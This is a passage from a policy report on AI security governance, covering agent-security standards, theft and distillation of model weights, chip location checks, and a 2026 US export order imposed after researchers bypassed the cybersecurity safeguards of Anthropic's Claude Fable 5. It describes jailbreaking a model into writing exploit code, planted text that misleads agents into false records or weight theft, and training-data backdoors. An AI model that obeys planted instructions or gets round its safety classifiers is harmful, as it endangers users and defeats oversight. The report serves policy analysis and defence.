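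NIST has started work on some of the gaps. In February 2026 CAISI launched an agent standards initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on security and identity. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on identifying and authorising agents and linking their actions to the people responsible, and named MCP as one of the standards the project might use. According to FDD, this work is needed because NIST's main catalogue of security controls relies on logs to attribute an action to a particular actor, which is difficult when agents create other agents.

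On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on the careful adoption of AI agents, written with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand agency, notes that the guidance covers risks from an agent's components and integrations as well as from its behaviour. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance advises organisations to build in security from the outset and start with lower-risk tasks. Starting with such tasks is sensible because it limits the damage from unforeseen attacks.

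Most of these rules and guidelines are voluntary for private companies. Federal agencies have to apply NIST's security controls and can pass requirements on to suppliers through contracts. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for high-risk systems. A bank or hospital can generally ignore the joint guidance without breaking any law, but an exporter that ignores the chip export rules breaks the law.

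The advice also applies regardless of where a model or its user comes from. The four weakest models in Google DeepMind's test each resisted only one scenario in 100. Three were Chinese (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), and the fourth was Google's own Gemini 3.6 Flash. A ban on Chinese models would have admitted Gemini, while a minimum standard for resisting attacks would have excluded all four.

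Any such standard would need frequent revision. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. An unchanged defence can also become inadequate against a stronger or more persistent attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in all 100 of Google DeepMind's scenarios when three weaker Gemini models attacked it with up to 150 attempts per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, the number of scenarios resisted fell to 87, and to 66 with the full 320 attempts.

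FDD's plan to retest agents after significant updates would miss this, because it was the attacker that improved. Agencies would also need to retest whenever attackers gain access to a much stronger model, which could happen several times a year. NIST took two months just to collect comments on agent security, and carmakers have until model year 2030 to replace Chinese connectivity hardware. A government can reasonably write lasting rules about permissions, logging and who must test an agent, but the attacks used in those tests, and the filters meant to stop them, may need to change within weeks.

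## How hardware and software risks affect each other

The factual case for a joint policy is that a weakness in one layer of the technology stack undoes protection in another. If that never happened, a government could run slow hardware rules and fast-changing software tests as separate programmes. For some risks, it plainly does happen. A rival that steals a finished model, or trains an imitation on its answers, gets part of what chip controls withhold. An export rule that requires chips to report their own location works only as well as their firmware.

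### Stealing the finished model

Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators for months, but running one copy takes very few. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which two servers with eight H200s each could hold with room to spare. A rival that stole the file would skip training, the stage that chip controls do most to obstruct, and a small smuggled shipment could supply the servers to run the model. The controls would still matter somewhat, because serving millions of people or running thousands of agents at once takes many more chips.

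RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* grades a developer's defences by the strongest attack they would probably stop.

| Security level | Attack the developer could probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| **SL2** | Professional but opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
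| **SL3** | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| **SL4** | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
| **SL5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 professionals, several years, up to $1 billion |

Chip controls are mainly about China, which could mount an attack of the kind in the last two rows. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, proposes a national programme that would include:

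- audits of AI companies' code, which can run to billions of lines, and tools to replace its insecure parts;
- chips and servers that resist tampering and don't leak secrets through their timing or radio emissions;
- background checks for staff, and controls that stop any one employee from copying or altering the weights alone;
- a government-owned data centre built to SL5, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars;
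- quarterly attacks by American intelligence agencies, some of them using an insider's credentials.

One of the cheaper measures is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file of weights would take more than 11 days to copy, which gives someone time to notice. But the limit fails if an attacker alters the firmware of the device that enforces it, or if an employee walks out with a disk that holds the file. The weights therefore depend on hardware, software and personnel security together, and a failure in any one of them may be enough for a theft to succeed.

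Nevo doubts that companies will pay for this themselves, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind competitors who spend less. When Nevo wrote the proposal, Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The programme would develop the tools for SL5 now and leave open whether to use all of them. That makes sense if the tools take years to build and the need could arise suddenly, though they won't stop a theft until they are used.

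### Learning a model from its answers

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, others can copy the model's capabilities through the interface the developer sells. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April. According to Just Security, OpenAI has also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits.

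Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought access from proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. An experiment in *DistillGuard* (2026) suggests the laboratories wanted this reasoning because models trained on answers without it perform worse. A small model scored 68.4 percent on a maths test before training and 67.8 percent after training on a larger model's full answers, but 31.4 percent when trained instead on the same answers without the reasoning.

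The US government went further than the companies in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six China-based companies and says distillation is the core of their AI development, "not merely a supplement". China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as common practice worldwide, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

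The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much capability moved. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One of Olmo 3's training sets of example answers had only about 20 billion. Still, he doubts that distillation was crucial to those laboratories' models.

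His main reason is that developers now do much of their training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's attempts can't replace the model's own, and generating its own takes most of the computing power. Distillation is therefore most useful near the start, when it gives a model its first examples of how to reason or work in a new field. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much if they lost access to American models.

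Small experiments are consistent with this picture but not conclusive. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), training on answers from leading models raised a very small model's score on school maths problems from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. On a harder test, the model reached only 12 to 16 percent, and training on ordinary questions and answers had already brought it to 11 percent. The large Chinese models start from a much higher level and go through many more stages of training.

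The two sides also disagree about a specific model. The advisory says Moonshot used "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks the timing makes any effect unlikely. The agencies may have evidence that he hasn't seen. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes a US official who sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

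Moonshot's own expectations are better evidence that distillation can't replace chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. It wouldn't expect such a delay if it could get most of its progress from training on Claude's answers.

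Still, distillation offers one direct way around chip controls. Accelerators in American companies' data centres generate the answers, so a distiller uses restricted computing power without buying or renting a chip. Lambert thinks it is much easier to get into a banned interface than to smuggle tens of thousands of GPUs. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because using the answers at scale takes advanced chips. The argument is sound but limited, and Anthropic also gains when its competitors have fewer chips.

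Defences against distillation can harm honest customers. The advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a company mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, that customer will get worse answers and may never find out.

### Illustration: what a leak costs the chip controls

Suppose that keeping chips from a rival is worth V to a government because it stops the rival from training a certain model. If the finished model leaks with probability p, and a leak gives the rival everything the chips would have given it, then the controls keep on average:

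V × (1 − p)

The second assumption is too strong for most leaks, since even a thief needs chips to run the model widely. If a leak destroys only a share s of the controls' value, V × (1 − p × s) remains. The table sets V at 100, and all the numbers are invented.

| Chance of a leak (p) | Value kept if a leak destroys all of it (s = 1) | Value kept if a leak destroys 30 percent (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
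| 5% | 95 | 98.5 |
| 25% | 75 | 92.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 85 |
| 100% | 0 | 70 |

Theft of the weights belongs nearer the middle column, with a probability p that depends on the developer's security level. Distillation belongs in the bottom row of the right-hand column, because it is almost certainly happening and the dispute is about s, the share of the controls' value that it removes. That share is small if Lambert is right, but it could be well above 30 percent if the US agencies are right.

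The formula also assumes that p stays the same however strict the controls are, which is doubtful because a laboratory that can't buy chips has more reason to steal or distil. Lambert thinks the shortage of GPUs is why Chinese laboratories have become good at distillation. If a stricter rule raises V from 100 to 120 but also raises p from 20 to 40 percent, then with s at 1 the value kept falls from 80 to 72, and the stricter rule is worth less. Nobody has measured how strongly p responds to stricter controls.

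Finally, V covers only one model. If each of four successive models has an independent 20 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 59 percent. But a stolen model becomes less of an advantage as newer ones appear, so one theft doesn't settle the competition.

### Chips that report where they are

Stolen and distilled models are software problems that weaken a hardware control. Location checks create a dependence in the other direction, because they use a chip's firmware to enforce a rule about where the chip may go. The simplest kind measures delay:

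1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can't be further away than:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 900 kilometres away. It therefore isn't on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because it could come from a smuggled chip or a congested network, and an inspector would still have to find out which.

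Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could check chips' locations by timing their replies, for less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure area that could sign the replies. A smuggler can't make a reply travel faster than light, but one who extracts the signing key can have a cheap computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The export rule then fails because of a firmware flaw, even if every seller filled in the paperwork honestly.

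How much harm a flaw in a chip's location check can do depends on what the chip does with the result. If the chip only reports its location, an attacker can fake the report or learn where customers keep their chips. If it shuts down when it can't prove its location, an attacker who interferes with the checks might be able to switch off a data centre. Ansari describes a proposed scheme in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. He thinks such off-switches need more research, and expects many governments to object to the leverage the switches would give whoever controls them.

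*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate design. A sealed enclosure would hold the chip and a second processor that checks what the chip does. If someone opened the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the chip's secrets, and nobody could trigger that circuit remotely. But the design could also require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and stop the chip if one didn't arrive. Anyone able to block the updates could then disable chips without touching the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues would make abuse harder by publishing the whole design and possibly requiring several governments to agree on the rules, though that requirement would give more parties the power to hold up a change.

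The same hardware could protect a model by encrypting its weights before they left the enclosure. Only approved chips could decrypt them, so a thief who copied the file could not run the model. This mechanism could lower p in the illustration but also add new ways to attack the chip. Petrie and colleagues think some version of it is feasible but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

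### The Chip Security Act and the H20

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where advanced chips end up. On 31 July 2025, while the bill was pending, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Washington had just agreed to let the company sell in China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

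Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have backdoors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile states would look for a way to use them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found flaws. He contrasted it with phone features that let owners find or wipe their own devices.

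Reber's argument is strong against a remote off-switch. It is weaker against a check that only signs a random number, which gives an attacker little to control. But a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else, and the check would send its results to a government that wants to restrict the buyer. Within weeks Chinese officials were discouraging companies from using the H20. They also wanted those companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext. Still, the American bill had made the concern more plausible.

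The bill doesn't necessarily require a location check in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic inspections. Inspections would add no firmware to attack, but Rehman objects that a site could move the evidence before a scheduled visit. The replica servers that the defendants in the March 2026 smuggling case allegedly set up for auditors would have failed a check that required signing a random number with a real chip's key.

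The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Even if Foster's account is right, it doesn't address Reber's objection about security, because a mechanism that is easy to build can still be dangerous.

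The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by 8 December the House's defence bill included the Act and Congress was on track to pass it within days.

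### Risks that stay in one layer

The agent that recorded a false blood pressure reading would have made the same mistake on a licensed H200, a smuggled one or a Chinese chip, because the planted sentence misled the model through its text. Measured boot would confirm that the server's firmware was genuine, and confidential computing would keep the data centre's staff from reading the user's records, but neither would stop the server from carrying out the misled agent's request.

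Poisoned training data poses a similar problem. A signature can show that nobody has changed a model's weights since training, but if the training data taught the model a backdoor, the weights will still pass the signature check. Conversely, better prompt-injection filters would not have stopped the front company, and they don't help a hospital waiting for replacement servers after an earthquake has closed a chip factory.

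Whether a software attack can spread to another layer depends largely on what the attacked program can access. Nevo's list of ways to steal model weights includes prompts that cause a system to run code. An agent that books chemistry lessons has no access to an AI laboratory's weights, so misleading it with a planted sentence could inconvenience its user but can't expose the weights. A coding agent inside the laboratory might have that access, and an agent that maintains servers might be able to install firmware, so the same sentence could start a theft or an act of sabotage if it misled either of them.

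## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to address a software weakness. Researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had begun selling to the public days earlier. Commerce responded by requiring a licence for any foreign national to use the model, and within hours it was unavailable to everyone, including Americans. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

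### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

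| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Officials learn that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sends Anthropic a letter, and the company switches off both models |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
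| 18 June | Four members of the House, two from each party, ask Commerce for its legal and factual basis |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts Mythos 5 for named organisations |
| 30 June | A third letter ends the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The letter of 12 June demanded an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The requirement covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter didn't require a worldwide shutdown, but it threatened criminal penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable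 way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone.

The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under export control, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This sequence may reflect licensing practice as well as concern about safeguards, since a licensing office is used to approving named customers and has no comparable procedure for approving a filter.

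The controls ended late on 30 June, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, sets out the terms. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter gave no criteria for judging either condition and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

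By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

### How an "is informed" letter works

An "is informed" letter applies only to the company that receives it, whereas an ordinary export control applies to everyone who sells a listed item. BIS tells the company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Secrecy and speed make sense in those cases because a public warning would give the buyer time to stock up.

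The letter to Anthropic named two products and no customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two legal bases:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA)** lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. According to a Reuters story, Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, an export-control expert said Commerce had never used this power before.
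- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)**, the rules BIS administers under that Act, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

To rely on these powers, Commerce had to treat a model as something export law controls and treat using the model as receiving it. It also had to stretch a rule about a few countries' military intelligence to cover every foreigner.

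### Is a model controlled technology?

The EAR define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item. A chip's blueprint easily fits that definition. For a model, Commerce's best candidate is the weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had controlled some weights, although BIS never enforced it. But the June letter controlled the models themselves, and Mayer Brown points out that it didn't specify which other item the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

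Commerce could argue instead that some of a model's answers are technology. If an answer contains information needed to build a cyberattack tool that export law already controls, giving it to a foreigner might count as an export. This theory would suit an order about particular dangerous outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter didn't mention outputs, and that a ban on access mostly concerns outputs that don't exist yet. The theory also wouldn't cover ordinary requests, such as tidying a spreadsheet, because the answers don't contain controlled information.

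The essay also suggests that Anthropic might qualify for an exception for widely disseminated software. That argument seems weak, since Anthropic sold access to Fable but kept the model itself secret. Commerce would have had trouble raising this objection, however, because if Fable's users never received the model, it is hard to see what Anthropic had exported to them.

### Is answering a prompt a release?

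When a user in Toronto asks Fable a question, the text travels to a server, which sends back an answer but not the model's weights. Export law covers both sending an item abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. In either case, Commerce has to show that answering the question transfers the model.

BIS's earlier statements appear to conflict with the letter. The agency's old opinions on cloud services were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule quoted by Harvard Law Review, BIS wrote that "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The pending Remote Access Security Act would also give BIS the power over remote access that the letter assumed it already had.

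Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, in which a competitor rebuilds part of a model from its answers. If that is possible, the answers carry some of the model, and Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned about distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the EAR expressly exclude object code from deemed exports.

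The distillation argument also doesn't fully support Commerce's position. Campaigns like those Anthropic has reported could justify a rule against bulk querying by rival laboratories, but one lawyer's question about a contract transfers hardly anything. Commerce has a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, since access to weights probably is a release. But Rozenshtein notes that those employees may include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

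BIS's November rule on rented chips is indirect evidence that the agency doubts the June order's theory that remote access is itself an export. If BIS had been confident in that theory, it could have regulated the rental directly.

### Can the rule reach every foreigner?

Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in named countries, which don't include Canada. Mayer Brown call a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent", but they accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing military intelligence use.

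Commerce's best answer is that the rule also covers diversion. A customer in Canada can resell an account to someone in China, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of buying access through proxy services. If nobody can tell who is using an account, a ban limited to a few countries may accomplish little. Commerce could also fall back on section 4817, which concerns the technology rather than particular users.

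But Americans can resell accounts too, and the order left their access legal. The order would have been easier to defend if Commerce had shown that foreign accounts were much more likely to reach military intelligence services. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban as a precaution against inadequate safeguards. The legal case therefore depended partly on how serious the bypass was, which the two sides disputed.

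### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed people in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Legion's main arguments were that the order exceeded every law it could conceivably rest on and that the major questions doctrine applied. Under that doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise executive actions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had considered the doctrine in February, when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

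Legion also cited the Berman Amendment, which exempts "informational materials" from controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This was probably its weaker argument, because Commerce relied on a different law, ECRA, and Harvard Law Review notes that the EAR contain no such exemption.

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended without a decision on these issues. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), dated 31 July, says that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic's models became available again. Commerce can therefore reuse the same legal theory, and another customer can challenge it.

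### The government's account and Anthropic's

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and competes with it. Rasser says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took findings by Amazon researchers to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

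Other officials put more blame on the company. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Officials say in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company dismissed their concerns. Fox's sources also say the government had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409, which had set up voluntary pre-release testing ten days earlier.

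Anthropic's side disputes most of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. According to another account from Anthropic's side, executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable before its release.

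Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is the most detailed technical evidence either side has published, and Amazon or the government could contradict it if it were false. But it comes from the company that wanted its product back on sale. It also shows only what the researchers obtained, and a more determined attacker might have obtained more. Fox reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. If so, a comparison with Haiku on a few vulnerabilities would understate the danger.

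Commerce has published nothing to support the more alarming version. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's report is accurate, the emergency is harder to explain.

The government's reasons were also not entirely consistent. The letter cited foreign military intelligence, while officials talked to reporters about the bypass and needing time to harden government systems. In September, Lutnick explained to Axios why he trusted Anthropic again: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026). He was describing the company's behaviour more than the model's risks. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, had celebrated the order in June. None of this proves retaliation, since officials could have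 disliked the company and still been sincerely worried about the model. A published technical finding would have made it easier to distinguish those motives.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the process at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required, because "is informed" letters don't need the formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications can require.

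That may be a complete answer for section 744.22, but it is less complete for section 4817. In the June letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before identifying the models as an emerging technology. If that process applied, Commerce wouldn't be excused from it because its own letter was informal.

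### Allies and cyber defenders

The order took a defensive tool away from people who were using it lawfully. Axios reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Nobody has published a measurement of what defenders failed to find or fix during the 18 days. The direct damage was probably limited because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, which defenders can work on without a frontier model.

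The interruption affected businesses more immediately. Some had built the models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task. They usually had no contractual remedy because Anthropic was obeying the law. Legion told the court that losing access was making it less viable.

The partial exemption helped American organisations first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos access to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Some defenders in allied countries therefore waited longest for a model meant for defence, although the order's legal basis was a threat from adversaries.

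After the order, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight, and the European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, since Americans lost access too. But a government that depends on a foreign model has to plan for what the supplier's government could do, even if it trusts that government's current intentions.

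Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Allies can't build their own frontier models as easily, and Rasser fears that unpredictable American decisions will push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and close behind. Chip controls also create supply problems for allies, but an export order can cut off a hosted model the same evening, while accelerators already delivered keep working.

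### Which problems belonged to the tool

Better officials could have used the same legal powers and avoided some of these problems. Commerce could have given its reasons, warned allied governments and exempted Anthropic's foreign engineers on the first day. It could also have limited the order to Fable, the model whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control-list entry with technical thresholds, so that other developers would know which models it considered a concern. The order's secrecy and haste are therefore weak evidence against a policy that covers hardware and software together.

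The government lacked a middle course partly because of a gap in the law. Rasser argues that it needs a credible evaluator and a separate legal power to act on the evaluator's findings. He wants the remedy to match the danger: a patch and monitoring for a narrow bypass, restricted access for a more serious one, and an emergency order for an acute threat. If Anthropic's description of the bypass is right, Fable would have needed only the patch, which was a large part of the eventual remedy.

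A more careful export order would still have sorted people by nationality. Nationality is roughly the right test for an accelerator, because the harm depends on who has it. But Fable's weakness was available to every user, so an American criminal could have exploited it, while a Canadian lawyer posed no danger. The retrained classifier reduced the risk from users of any nationality. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks more generally whether a system "built around controlling things can effectively govern capabilities".

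Licensing suited Mythos fairly well because the model was already protected largely by a list of approved users, and the list attached to the 26 June letter was another one. Licensing fitted the other version of the model badly, although both versions were software and used the same weights.

Hosted models are also much easier to control than chips, at least for a government that has power over the host. BIS struggles to find accelerators after delivery, but one letter to one company took Fable offline worldwide within hours. That ease makes such orders tempting even when they don't suit the problem. They also work only on American companies. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, and Commerce couldn't have withdrawn it.

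Putting hardware and software specialists in the same department didn't solve the problem either. They can work in one department without having agreed on when a test result justifies a restriction. BIS and CAISI both belong to Commerce, so it had the power to restrict a model and the staff to test it. But Commerce published no test results with the order, and Kessler referred questions about the analysis from one office to the other.

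A scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners might help governments decide on restrictions. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. But the companies writing the scale also sell the models being bypassed, so a government that used it would need its own testers to do the scoring.

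## Who is responsible in the United States

At least ten US offices have some part in AI security, and no statute puts any one of them in charge of the whole subject. BIS and CAISI, the two offices at the centre of the June episode, both answer to the Commerce Secretary, but most of the others don't.

### Powers and budgets

The table's last column refers to the five cases of the front company, the altered server, the hijacked agent, the copied model and the rented chips. The dollar figures are approximate budgets for fiscal 2024 and give only a sense of scale.

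| Body | Main powers | Money or staff | Cases it could act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BIS** (Commerce) | Requires export licences, fines violators, blacklists foreign companies | $191 million | Front company, rented chips; copied model, by blacklisting the imitator |
| **Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services** (part of BIS) | Blocks imports and purchases of technology from suppliers tied to foreign adversaries | Part of BIS's budget | Altered server, if such a supplier made it |
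| **NIST, including CAISI** (Commerce) | Writes standards, and tests models when developers agree | $1.5 billion, with up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor | Altered server and hijacked agent, through standards and tests |
| **CISA** (Homeland Security) | Orders civilian agencies to fix their systems, advises everyone else | $2.9 billion; lost about a third of its staff in 2025 | Altered server and hijacked agent, in civilian agencies |
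| **NSA, including its AI Security Center** (Pentagon) | Sets security rules for classified and military systems, helps willing companies | Classified | Altered server, hijacked agent, copied model |
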